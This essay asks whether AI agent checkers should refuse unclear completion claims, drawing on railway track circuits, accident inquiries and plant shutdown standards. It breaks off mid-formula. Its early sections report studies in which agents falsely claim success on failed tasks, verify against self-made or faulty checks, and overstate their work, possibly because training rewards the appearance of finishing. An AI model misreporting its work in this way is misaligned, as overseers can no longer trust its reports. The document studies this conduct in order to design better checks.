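# Fail-safe defaults from railways and process plants applied to AI agents: should an unclear completion claim be refused?

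## The problem: deciding whether an agent has finished

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that its faults lead to a harmless condition. Lifts, for instance, have a ratchet mechanism that keeps the cabin from dropping if the cable breaks. Railways and process plants such as refineries also apply it to missing information. If the equipment does not reliably show that the line is clear or the pressure is normal, the train or the plant stops. Some designers of AI agents have adopted this rule, and their systems treat a task as unfinished when it is unclear whether the agent has finished it.

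Refusing finished work because the completion claim was unclear wastes time and money, and in some settings the delay is itself dangerous. So although the fail-safe rule seems cautious, applying it to AI agents needs an argument, and one that holds for a railway may not hold for a program that rebooks flights or repairs software.

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts through tool calls. The model reasons about the task, calls a tool (a shell command, a database query, a movement of a robot arm), reads the result and repeats the process. The software around this loop, called the harness, determines which tools the model has, how it receives error messages, and when a run ends.

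### How a run ends

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that control robot arms, lists the usual ways a run ends: the agent declares the task complete, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. Harnesses can also stop a run. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models across six harnesses and found that one harness, OpenHands, had cut off 55 runs because the model kept repeating the same failing action. Only one of those runs scored above zero. When a run ends this way, the log at least records that something went wrong.

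A run is difficult to judge when the agent stops on its own and presents the job as done. A completion claim is a statement that the job is done, or simply the act of stopping where stopping means "finished". Li and colleagues read through all 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3, running in the harness openJiuwen, had failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. In 35 of them the agent had written a final report, and each time it stated that every requirement had passed verification.

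These agents had often done some checking, but against a standard of their own. None of the harnesses shows the agent the grader's criterion during the run, so the agent has to write its own acceptance test and ends up producing both the work and the evidence behind its final report. One task asked for the design of an 8-bit game console whose video output had to match a reference picture pixel for pixel. Kimi K3's repairs cut the mismatch by a factor of more than 100. Then, instead of removing the last defect, it compared frame 60 of its own model with frame 40 of the console's output, got a mismatch of zero and took that as proof. When the harness prompted it to check again, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison and again reported exact output. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

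### How often the claim is false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents that fail claim success. The larger part of the study uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer-service agent for an airline, a retailer or a telecom company, and a simulator plays the customer. After the conversation, a script compares the final state of the system with the state the task required, so the verdict does not depend on what the agent wrote. Advani collected 9,876 recorded runs from eight model families on the public leaderboard. The final state was correct in 8,146 of them.

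Advani sorted the agents' closing messages in the 1,730 failures by matching phrases, with "successfully" and "all set" marking claims of success and "I cannot" and "transferred to a human" marking admissions of failure or hand-offs. By this count, 616 failures (35.6%) ended in a false claim of success, 753 in an honest admission or a hand-off, and 361 in an ambiguous message. The method is crude, but its labels agreed with a manual reading of 200 messages in 91.5% of cases. False claims of success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning that the action must have worked, without checking.

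The rate of false claims varied even more between settings, at 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks the simulated customer, like the agent, can inspect the state of the system, which may suppress false claims. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain with this feature and contains just 15 false claims.

AppWorld, the study's other benchmark, needs no phrase matching because its agents, which operate simulated email, payment and music apps, finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". That figure is now mostly of historical interest because the models were GPT-4o and others of its generation. It covers only two of the four agent designs tested, since the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished,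 regardless of the outcome.

These figures are all shares of failures, but someone who receives a completion claim needs to know the share of claims that are true. If we leave aside the ambiguous messages and assume that every successful tau2-bench run also ended in a claim, there were 8,762 claims, of which 7% were false. The false share was about 11% for airline, 12% for retail and less than half a percent for telecom. Most claims are therefore true, but largely because most runs succeed. The estimated chance of success was 82% before reading the closing message and rose to 93% after reading a claim.

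A completion claim is even weaker evidence when the agent controls a robot. RUIBench sets 30 manipulation tasks, among them the Tower of Hanoi, finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card. The agents receive only camera and joint-sensor data. A separate scorer judges success from the recorded physical trajectory, and the agent does not see the verdict. Reaching the goal does not end the episode, so the agent has to decide for itself when it is done. Bai and colleagues tested two strong recent systems, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes with a completion claim, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed episodes with one. Both agents claimed completion in more than 90% of all episodes, and 26.0% of Claude Code's claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false. A claim from Claude Code is therefore very weak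 evidence, since it raises the chance that the task is done only from about 70% to 74%.

The study's highest share of failures with false completion claims, 87.5% (14 of 16), comes from a side experiment of 60 episodes, which tested whether automatic checks on each grasp and placement would help. The share fell to 81.2% (13 of 16) when the interface reported failed actions to the agent, and to 75.0% (15 of 20) when it also retried them. The number of false claims barely changed, and the share fell with retries only because there were more failures.

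The agents also had enough information to recognise most of their false claims. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the last camera frames that the agent had already received, and the judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents made most of the false claims without looking at the scene again.

Admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the record of what they did. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a system can usually accept "I did not finish" without checking and check only claims of "done".

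An agent can also do real work and still falsely report that it has finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 unfaithful claims, 69.3% of its total, as overstated success. In one case the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy.

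Why agents do this is less certain. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task when graders cannot tell whether they really did. The paper does not test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its o3 model.

### Refusing the unclear case

Because the agent's word is weak evidence, a separate checker has to decide whether to accept it. The checker can be a test suite, a script that inspects a database, a second model or a person. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts unfinished or wrong work, and a false refusal occurs when it rejects work that was finished and correct. (Refusal here means not accepting a claim or not letting an action proceed, not a chatbot declining a harmful request.) Checkers make both errors at rates that vary a good deal,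 and using a second language model doesn't easily solve the problem. None of the judge models that Advani tried scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, apparently because confident closing language swayed them too.

Sometimes a checker reaches no verdict. The refusal default is the rule that counts such a case as a refusal. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends that people who write agent loops apply it to whatever their checks cannot measure.

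Faramesh is a control layer for agents that builds in the rule. Fatmi (2026) describes it in *Faramesh* on behalf of its developer. When an agent proposes an action, such as deploying a payment service, Faramesh rewrites the proposal in a standard form, so that different wordings of the same request become identical, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the result. It then checks the action against the operator's policy and the current state of the system, permits, defers or denies it, and logs the decision. A permit produces a signed record tied to the fingerprint, and the tool that would carry out the action must reject any request without a valid record. If the control layer crashes, times out or finds no policy, it issues no record, so the action doesn't run. In a test with 200 timeouts and emergency stops, Faramesh denied or deferred all 200 actions. This confirms that the default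 works as designed, but it doesn't show how many legitimate actions Faramesh holds up in ordinary use.

Faramesh can block an action before it happens, so refusing a proposed refund leaves the customer's account unchanged. A completion claim comes afterwards, and refusing a claim that the refund was sent doesn't affect whether the money has moved.

A similar product gives an idea of the drawbacks. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studied Oathpost, a control layer that writes every decision into a database before it answers and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, and no decision that reached a client was missing from the record. But 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, came after the client's two-second deadline. A client set to fail closed (to refuse when no answer arrives) refuses such a call even if the late answer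 was "allow". Writing the record also took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. By default, an unanswered call goes ahead and leaves a marker in a log, though the operator can change the setting to refuse it.

A failed lookup does not show that the thing sought is absent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a system that diagnoses "no outage" because it could not reach the telemetry. The paper's remedy is to withhold the conclusion or pass the case to a person, and to name the missing item. By the same reasoning, a checker that refuses an unclear claim should record the claim as unclear, because it has not found the work to be wrong.

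### Stopping and carrying on

Computer scientists distinguish safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, from liveness, meaning that the system keeps making progress. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* (2016), following a classification that Gärtner published in 1999, describes a fail-safe system as one that keeps safety but gives up liveness when a fault occurs. Its example is a junction where an error turns every traffic light red, so the lights don't send cars into each other's path, but no car gets through. By contrast, what most people call fault tolerance is masking faults so that the system keeps both properties, usually by using spare parts. An airliner with several engines has to work this way because it cannot stop in mid-air.

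Engineers define "fail-safe" in different ways. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) collects definitions from several fields and finds, for example, that NASA's can include continuing to control an operation after a failure. The most useful definition in the collection is Kopetz's, which says that a fail-safe system detects its failures, then identifies and quickly reaches a safe state. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent and stays absent without further action. A system that has no such state cannot be fail-safe by Kopetz's definition.

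*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a paper on particle accelerators, calls fail-safe design particularly useful where the consequences of a fault are intolerable. It warns against the temptation to correct the fault and keep running, because that can put the machine into an unknown state, and adds that the system must also alert the people who can fix the problem. Many agent systems do more or less what the paper warns against. Refusing a completion claim often sends the agent back to work with its tools still active, rather than stopping it as a red signal would stop a train.

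### The argument from computer security

The best-known argument for refusing by default in software concerns access to data. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for systems that control who may read or change stored information. One of them, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a system denies access unless a rule allows it.

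Their first reason is that the designers of a large system will have given some objects too little thought, and it is safer if those objects are closed. Their second is that mistakes in the mechanism itself are easier to notice when it grants explicit permission. Such a mechanism tends to fail by refusing someone who should have access, which "will be quickly detected", presumably because the person complains. A mechanism that works by explicit exclusion tends to fail by letting in someone it should keep out, and that "may go unnoticed in normal use".

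The point about silent permission applies very well to completion claims. The airline customer who reads that a refund is on its way has no reason to look further, so the failure surfaces weeks later, if at all. The point about noisy refusal is less certain. When an automatic checker refuses finished work, the refusal often goes to the agent, which does the job again and resubmits it. Each repeat adds to the bill, and nobody has been inconvenienced enough to report a fault. The 1975 argument applies in full only where refusals reach a person who can see that the work is done.

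Saltzer and Schroeder also recognized that refusal can cause harm. Their list of security violations includes denial of use, in which an intruder keeps a legitimate user from the data. They describe their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

### The break-even rule

What their argument leaves open is how much worse one error has to be than the other. A short calculation settles that. Let *p* be the probability that the work is complete, given everything the checker has to go on. Let *A* be the loss from a false acceptance and *R* the loss from a false refusal, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Accepting the claim does damage only if the work is incomplete, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. Refusing does damage only if the work is complete, so its expected loss is *pR*. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

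*pR* < (1 − *p*)*A*

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *p*(*A* + *R*) < *A*, and therefore

*p* < *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Suppose an agent reports that it has moved a company's customer records to a new system. Switching off the old system too early would mean a loss of 100 units, and rechecking a finished migration would mean a loss of 5. Accepting the report has the lower expected loss only if the probability that the migration is complete is above 100/105, or about 0.95. Even at a probability of 0.9, accepting has an expected loss of 10 and refusing has an expected loss of 4.5, so the report should be refused.

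Now suppose the agent has drafted instructions for customers during an outage. Sending an incomplete draft causes a loss of 10, because a correction has to follow, while holding back a finished one causes a loss of 40, because customers go without help. Accepting the draft has the lower expected loss when the chance that it is complete is above 10/50, or 0.20. At a 90% chance, accepting has an expected loss of 1 and refusing has one of 36. At 50%, the expected loss from refusing is still four times that from accepting.

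The odds of completion needed to accept a claim depend only on the ratio of the two losses. They must be better than 20 to 1 in the migration case but only better than 1 to 4 in the outage case. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about detection applies to the losses, since an error that nobody notices keeps doing damage and so raises *A* or *R*.

When the claim is the only evidence, the measured value of *p* in tau2-bench is about 0.89 for airline tasks, 0.88 for retail and above 0.99 for telecom. In RUIBench it is 0.74 for Claude Code and 0.78 for Codex. At these rates, refusing is the better choice everywhere except telecom if the losses are those of the migration, but accepting is better everywhere, including for robots, if they are those of the outage.

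An unconditional refusal default assumes, without estimating *p*, that every unclear case lies below the threshold. Where a false acceptance is a thousand times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 0.999, and the assumption is nearly always harmless. Where the losses are closer together, whether the assumption holds depends on *p*, which in turn depends on why the case is unclear. The default refuses the claim whatever the reason. If the checker's network connection dropped, that is no evidence about the work, and *p* stays where it was before the check. If the agent says it ran a test and the log has no record of it, *p* falls sharply.

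## Railway signals that fail to red

Railways have used a refusal default for about 150 years. A track circuit, which detects whether a stretch of line is empty, gives the same reading for a train, a broken wire and a flat battery, so the signal turns red in all three cases. Accident investigators have documented what this default prevents and what can happen to the trains it stops.

### How a track circuit works

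Engineers divide the line into sections and insulate the rails of each section from those of the next. They connect a low-voltage power supply across the two rails at one end of each section and a relay across them at the other. The relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed. While the section is empty, current runs along one rail, through the electromagnet and back along the other rail, so the relay stays closed and the signal can show green.

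When a train enters the section, its steel wheels and axles connect the two rails. Most of the current takes this easier path, too little reaches the relay's coil, and the relay drops. The signal's wiring runs through the relay's contacts, so the signal turns red without anyone on the train having to send a message.

A dead battery or a broken wire also cuts off current to the relay coil. A broken rail usually does too, because the current has to travel the whole length of the section from the power supply at one end to the relay at the other. The signal can show green only while current keeps reaching the relay, so green requires continuous proof that the line is clear. If the current stops for any reason, the signal turns red without needing proof that the line is blocked.

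William Robinson, the American engineer who invented this circuit, first tried the opposite arrangement. His earlier signals at Ludlow, Pennsylvania, showed "clear" when they had no power, and a train had to complete a circuit to change them. A broken wire therefore left the signal at "clear" even with a train in the section. Robinson recognised this weakness and replaced the design in 1872.

Both of Robinson's designs could detect a train, but they treated a missing current differently. Anyone who writes a checker for AI agents faces the same choice. If the checker accepts work unless a test reports an error, it has the same weakness as the Ludlow signals, because a test program that crashes at the start reports no errors. A checker modeled on the 1872 design accepts work only if the test program reports that it ran every test and all of them passed.

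### Faults that lead to green

Railway engineers call a fault a right-side failure if it leads to a stop and a wrong-side failure if it leads to a false "proceed". The great majority of track circuit faults are right-side, but some are not. Rust, sand or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so current still reaches the relay. In one relay, a metal washer slipped off and jammed the contacts in the "clear" position.

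At Clapham Junction in London, in December 1988, a stray wire fed current into a signalling circuit that should have been dead. A signal showed green instead of red, and the collision that followed killed 35 people. Engineers can guard against this with double switching, in which a relay works only if both its positive and negative connections are complete, so it would take two stray wires at once to cause a false green.

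Interference can have the same effect as a stray wire. In 2009, a collision on the Washington Metro killed nine people. Investigators preliminarily found that a track circuit's transmitter had begun to oscillate and that its output was reaching the receiver across the equipment cabinet instead of through the rails. The receiver was therefore picking up a signal that appeared to show the track was empty.

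The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, also uses Clapham Junction as its standard example of a wrong-side failure. ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) attributes such failures to mistakes by the people who design, install, test and repair equipment that is meant to fail safely. The reforms after the accident addressed these mistakes by introducing systematic competence checks in signalling departments and limiting the working hours of safety-critical staff.

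A mistake during alterations also led to a collision in India on 2 June 2023. The Coromandel Express received a green signal to run straight through a station on the main line, but the points, the movable rails that switch a train between tracks, were set for a side track where a goods train was standing. India's Commission of Railway Safety (2026) attributes the collision to lapses in work on the signalling circuits.

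Each set of points has one relay for its "normal" position and one for its "reverse" position, and the two should never be energised together. The Commission recommended that the system treat this contradiction as a fault, shut down and let no train over the points. The railways revised their standard circuit in August 2024. A fail-safe default covers only the unclear states its designers have identified, and they can overlook a contradiction between two sensors more easily than a dead battery.

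Wrong-side failures can also go unnoticed. ORR says that at many signal boxes, staff discover that a track circuit has missed a train only if a signaller happens to be looking at the right part of the display panel at the time. The recorded number of such failures may therefore be too low. Newer systems raise an alert when track circuits operate in an unexpected order. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that wrongly granting permission is harder to notice than wrongly refusing it.

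### After a false red

A right-side failure stops the trains. The newer version of the regulator's guidance, ORR's *Command, controlling and signalling*, calls this "safe in the short term". To limit the delay, most railway organisations then switch to degraded working, the manual procedures that keep trains moving after the signalling has failed to the stop condition. ORR considers these procedures inherently vulnerable because they have few engineering controls and depend on people following the process and communicating very well. It advises railways to avoid degraded working as far as possible, for instance by monitoring equipment remotely and repairing it before it fails.

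So a right-side failure, though harmless in itself, moves trains from a well-protected way of running to a poorly protected one. In the break-even rule, the loss from a false refusal, *R*, therefore includes a small chance of the collision that the refusal was supposed to prevent.

Such a collision happened in West Bengal on 17 June 2024. The automatic signals between Rangapani and Chatterhat stations had failed at 05:52, and trains were leaving Rangapani with paper forms that authorised their drivers to pass the failed signals. According to the official inquiry, which the Commission of Railway Safety (2026) has published in abstract, the Kanchanjunga Express left at 08:33 and was stopping at the signals, as its instructions required. A container train followed at 08:44. At about 08:50 the express had just stopped at another signal when the container train approached from behind at 78 km/h.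 The container train's driver saw the express and applied the emergency brake, but the train was still travelling at about 40 km/h when it hit. Five coaches derailed. The collision killed 10 people and injured 43, according to The Hindu's report on the inquiry's interim findings.

The inquiry attributed the collision to "lapses at multiple levels" and listed five:

- The station had issued form T/A 912, although the rules required a different form, T/D 912, when all the signals had failed.
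- The drivers should have received a caution order with their forms, and nobody issued one.
- Neither the driver nor the train manager of the container train had a walkie-talkie.
- The station master had not obtained the train manager's signature on the form.
- Drivers and station masters had received too little instruction in these procedures and misunderstood them.

According to The Hindu, the interim report found that even the inspectors who taught the rules were unsure which procedure went with the form, and it called the collision an "Accident-in-Waiting". Every item on the list concerns either procedure or communication, and ORR says degraded working depends on both.

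The railway did have a stricter procedure. The Deccan Herald, citing the magazine *Frontline*, reported that once managers declare a signal failure "prolonged", the line changes to absolute block working, under which a train may not enter the section until the one ahead has left it. The managers made no such declaration for three hours. Had they done so in time, the container train would have waited at Rangapani until the express had left the section. The danger came from letting trains pass the red signals with less protection than the railway's own rules provided, so Rangapani is a poor argument against signals that fail to red.

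### A stopped train on a busy line

The express was in danger because it had stopped and no working signal protected it from the train behind. Railways have known of this hazard since the nineteenth century. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines, describes an early answer in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. If a train stopped on the line, the guard at the rear had to walk back immediately for at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. He laid detonators, small explosive charges that go off under a passing wheel, at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of a mile behind the train.

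A driver who ran over a detonator had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The rule book thus applied the refusal default to communication between people, where no relay could enforce it. It also required everyone likely to be near an obstruction, from engine drivers to gatekeepers, to carry detonators on duty, and authorised each of them to use them.

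Faster trains made the rule impractical, since guards would have had to walk further to give the next driver room to brake. Crews now call the signaller by radio or lineside telephone. They can also clip a wire across the two rails, which affects the track circuit as a train would and turns the signals behind their train red. The clip would not help on a line where the automatic signals have already failed, as at Rangapani.

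### Passengers who leave the train

A long stop can also endanger the people on board. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) has reported on several trains that stood between stations until the passengers got out or had to be helped out. The three cases below show how a stop that is safe at first can become dangerous, though none of them began with a false red.

A train lost power near Kentish Town in London in May 2011, and its passengers waited almost three hours for assistance (RAIB, 2012). In November 2017, a faulty component applied the brakes of a train carrying about 450 people just outside Peckham Rye station, and the driver could not release the brakes. The driver and a member of the station's staff began evacuating passengers while the electric rail beside the train was still live, according to RAIB's *Detrainment onto live track near Peckham Rye* (2018).

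RAIB examined the third case, at Lewisham in south-east London, in more detail. On 2 March 2018, ice on the conductor rail prevented a train from drawing enough power to move properly. Signalling staff had sent a second train close behind it, and a red signal held that train outside the station for more than an hour. The signal was correct, because there was a train ahead. But the second train had stopped across a junction, the train behind it blocked another junction, and seven more trains could not move.

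The carriages were crowded and had no toilets. At about 18:41 a passenger climbed down onto the track while the conductor rail was live and trains could still run on the adjacent lines. About 30 others from the same train followed, a few possibly before the power was off. Three people got off the train behind and crossed lines that may have been live. Staff could not restore the power because passengers were on the track, and trains stood still for around four and a half hours. Nobody was seriously injured.

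The signallers could have used a procedure called emergency permissive working, which would have let the second train pass the red signal and enter the platform once the first train had moved far enough ahead. They did not decide to use it until after the first passenger had got out. RAIB's *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019) attributes the delay to poor management of the disruption and to nobody having declared the train stranded in good time. Simon French, then the chief inspector, said that serious delays on such busy routes "can themselves be a safety issue".

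RAIB's *The safe management of abnormal train-operating events* (2020), a summary of lessons from its investigations, identifies slow recognition of this kind as a recurring problem. Staff expect the train to move soon, so they put off intervening, and passengers get onto the track before staff act. Other trains then have to stop and the power has to be switched off, which prolongs the delay and can spread it to more trains.

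### Four conditions behind the railway default

The railway's rule of treating every unclear reading as a train rests on four conditions:

1. The stopped state is safe and stays safe without further action.
2. Faults push the equipment physically towards that state.
3. A false stop announces itself, and someone repairs the fault.
4. A false stop costs little compared with a collision.

An AI agent system that copies the rule needs an equivalent of each. The railway accidents show that some hold considerably better than others.

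A stopped train is safer than a moving one, but it stays safe only if something protects it from behind and the people on board stay there. At Lewisham the passengers stayed on board for about an hour, but passengers who think they are in danger may leave much sooner. Perez recounts how smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park in 2013. The passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out of a train that stood partly in a tunnel.

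On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform. For this kind of warning, the railway has given up the rule that an unclear danger means an immediate stop, because a tunnel is a bad place to stop.

The physical bias towards stopping trains is strongest in the track circuit, where a loss of current drops the relay whether or not anyone notices. Wiring mistakes defeated it at Clapham Junction and in the Coromandel accident. The protection also ends at the signal, since a red light does not brake a train. Britain has added equipment that brakes trains at the riskier signals, and ORR estimates that this has cut the risk from trains passing red signals on the main line by about 85%. In India, the Rangapani inquiry counted 208 cases of trains passing red signals between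 April 2019 and March 2024, 12 of which ended in collisions. It urged the railways to introduce Kavach, an Indian automatic braking system, as a top priority.

Degraded working has no mechanism that stops a train by default. The driver of the container train at Rangapani had no caution order and no walkie-talkie, and neither omission slowed the train. The missing information left it free to run, as a broken wire did in Robinson's first signals. The 1898 rule about silence after a detonator was meant to give a manual procedure the same default as a relay, but it worked only if the driver obeyed it.

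Staff do notice false stops. At Rangapani they knew about the failure for almost three hours before the collision, whereas nobody at Clapham Junction knew that the signal was wrong until trains collided. Repair is less certain. According to The Hindu, the interim report found that a single technician had been left to run the signal control office that night, and that senior signalling officials had been informed but did not go there. At Lewisham, 40 minutes passed before anyone alerted a nearby manager who was trained and equipped to clear the ice. Staff may also respond less well to frequent false stops because they get used to working around them. The inquiry did not say this had happened at Rangapani, but its first recommendation was to make the signals more reliable, and the new rules that followed in August 2024 standardised the paper forms.

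A false red usually causes delay and inconvenience, which are minor compared with 35 deaths. At Lewisham thousands of people had a miserable evening, and some were lucky not to be hurt. At Rangapani the result was a collision. These reports do not record how many trains got through safely, so it is hard to estimate how often degraded working ends in a collision.

Official statistics can also hide the harm from false reds. In the Ministry of Railways' reply to parliament, *Kanchanjunga Express* (2024), the minister put the number of train accidents due to signalling at four between April 2019 and November 2024. The Rangapani accident began with a signal failure, but the inquiry had classified it as an "error in train working", so it is presumably not one of the four. An estimate based only on the signalling category would leave out the ten deaths at Rangapani.

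## Plant shutdown systems and the price of a false trip

Automatic shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants follow the same rule as railway signals: an equipment fault should stop the process. Their engineers are more explicit than railway engineers about the consequences of a false stop. The main safety standard requires designers to specify how often a system may stop the plant unnecessarily, and engineers have formulas for how a change that reduces false stops affects the chance of failing to stop when needed, and vice versa.

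### From sensor to valve

A safety instrumented function is a chain of equipment that detects one particular danger and brings the plant to a safe state. It consists of a sensor, a logic solver (the computer or relay circuit that makes the decision) and a final element, usually a valve. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a line where pipework rated to 139 bar meets pipework rated to 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure. If the pressure reaches 48 bar, the logic solver closes two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow alone.

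Engineers usually design such a function as "de-energise to trip". While the plant runs, a current holds the valve open, typically against a spring. To trip the plant, the logic solver cuts the current and the spring closes the valve. A severed cable or a blown fuse has the same effect, just as a broken wire drops the relay in a track circuit.

Foord and Howard (2007), in *Energise or De-Energise to Trip?*, explain this long-established practice as a guard against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once. For example, if the valves needed power to close, a single power cut would leave them all open.

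Some parts of the chain are less biased towards stopping than others. According to failure data in Foord and Howard's slides, *Energise to trip?*, about 90% of relay failures leave the circuit open, which in this design stops the plant. But in about 80% of valve failures, the valve sticks or lets fluid pass when it should be shut. Transmitters can also fail unsafely, because a dead one tends to give a low signal, which would not set off a high-pressure trip. One remedy is a reverse-acting transmitter, whose signal falls as the pressure rises, so a dead one would tend to cause a trip. Foord and Howard warn that this makes the equipment harder to understand and manage.

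Some plants also need power to stay safe. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects large chemical plants to fail to a safe state when they lose power, but its guidance *Electrical power systems* accepts that some have to maintain power. Foord and Howard sketch two versions of a reactor that receives a dose of inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. In the de-energised version, a power cut would inject the inhibitor and presumably spoil the batch, while in the energised version it would leave the reactor without this protection. They conclude that energising to trip can work but leaves more room for mistakes.

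### A limit on false trips

A spurious trip is a plant shutdown that the safety system triggers when there is no danger. The first edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires designers to specify a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" (IEC, 2003). The same list of requirements covers how staff reset the system after a shutdown, restart the plant, and may bypass a function and later clear the bypass. Ye notes that a later edition keeps the limit on spurious trips and applies it to each safety function.

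Ye adds that safety engineers often ignore the limit in practice. A related standard, IEC 61508, classes a fault that causes a false trip as a "safe failure", and neither standard provides a formula for the rate. Engineers focus on the probability that the function will fail when needed, because this determines its safety rating.

Ye gives three reasons to care about false trips, two of which concern safety. The first is that they undermine operators' trust in the function, which may lead them to bypass it, sometimes permanently. The second is that people have to investigate each trip and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. The third is lost production.

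Ye does not measure how often operators bypass a function after false trips, so this reason rests on engineering experience. The same thing could happen with AI agents. If a checker refuses a developer's finished work several times, the developer will look for the setting that turns the checker off, and may forget to turn it back on.

A false trip can also be dangerous in itself. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the examples of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving and a valve that closes without cause at the outlet of a production separator, the vessel that separates oil, gas and water on an oil installation. Closing that valve is not necessarily safe, because fluid may still be flowing into the vessel.

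The standard is also more flexible than a plain refusal default when the safety system detects a fault in itself. If a function has a spare sensor and one sensor fails, the plant may shut down or keep running while technicians repair the sensor. If the repair takes longer than the designers assumed in their reliability calculation, the plant must go to a safe state.

If a safety function has no backup and acts only in occasional emergencies, the plant may keep running while the function is faulty, but it needs temporary measures that reduce the risk by at least as much as the working function did. The plant must always take action to reach a safe state only if the function has no backup and has to work continuously to prevent an accident. A broken sensor is an unclear case, like an inconclusive verdict, in which a checker reports that it could not judge the work. The process industry lets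 a plant with a broken sensor keep running for a limited time, provided that something else supplies the missing protection.

### Restarting the plant

Some figures support Ye's second reason, human error on restart. In a 2018 digest on startups and shutdowns, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) cited two: incidents are five times as frequent during startup as during normal operation, and half of refinery incidents occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

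Both figures rest on sources from the 1990s. The first comes from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored organisation. The book took it from a 1992 survey that covered only large property losses. The second comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers, who based it on three articles from 1998. They add that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations. Together, their two percentages imply that incidents are at least nine times as frequent per hour during these operations as in normal running.

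That estimate is probably too high for restarts, because the ExxonMobil engineers' category of "transient operations" also includes runaway reactions, emergency responses and leaks, so some of the incidents fall into it almost by definition. Neither figure separates out restarts after a false trip. Those restarts may be safer than average because nothing was wrong with the process, or more dangerous because nobody planned the stop.

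The reasons startups are hazardous have changed less than the data. CCPS's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin for plant workers, mentions vague instructions, manual valves left in the wrong position, pressure to resume production, and operators tired from long hours during the shutdown. The ExxonMobil engineers point out that as plants become more reliable, their operators get less practice at starting them. A plant that rarely trips falsely will have fewer restarts, but each may be riskier.

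The three accidents in the CSB's digest show what can go wrong when equipment is stopped or restarted, though none began with a false trip. At a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, a vessel exploded and two people died when workers restarted a unit after a long outage. They had not tested and calibrated the equipment, and the operators had too little training on the new control system. At First Chemical in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column exploded five weeks after its shutdown. The staff had stopped the column without putting it into a safe state. They had left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside and believed they had isolated the column, but steam was leaking through the valves and heating it.

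A false trip forces a restart, when the plant most needs its safety devices, and gives operators a reason to distrust them. The CSB advises against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting during a startup or shutdown.

### Voting between sensors

Plants reduce false trips mainly by having several sensors vote. In M-out-of-N voting, the function trips when at least M of its N sensors signal danger. One-out-of-two voting trips if either sensor signals danger, two-out-of-two voting trips only if both do, and two-out-of-three voting trips if at least two of the three do.

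Ye's formulas show how these arrangements compare. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor falsely reports danger at a rate *λ* of 5 times per million hours, 5% of these failures have a common cause that affects all the sensors at once (*β* = 0.05), and a repair takes 24 hours (*τ*). A single sensor causes false trips at the rate *λ*, which is 0.044 per year of 8,760 hours, or one every 23 years. With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can cause a false trip, so the rate doubles to 2*λ*, or 0.088 a year.

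With two-out-of-three voting, one false report isn't enough. Any of the three sensors can fail first, at a combined rate of 3(1 − *β*)*λ* for failures without a common cause. One of the other two then has to fail before the repair is finished, which has a probability of about 2(1 − *β*)*λτ*. Multiplying these and adding the common-cause failures gives the false trip rate:

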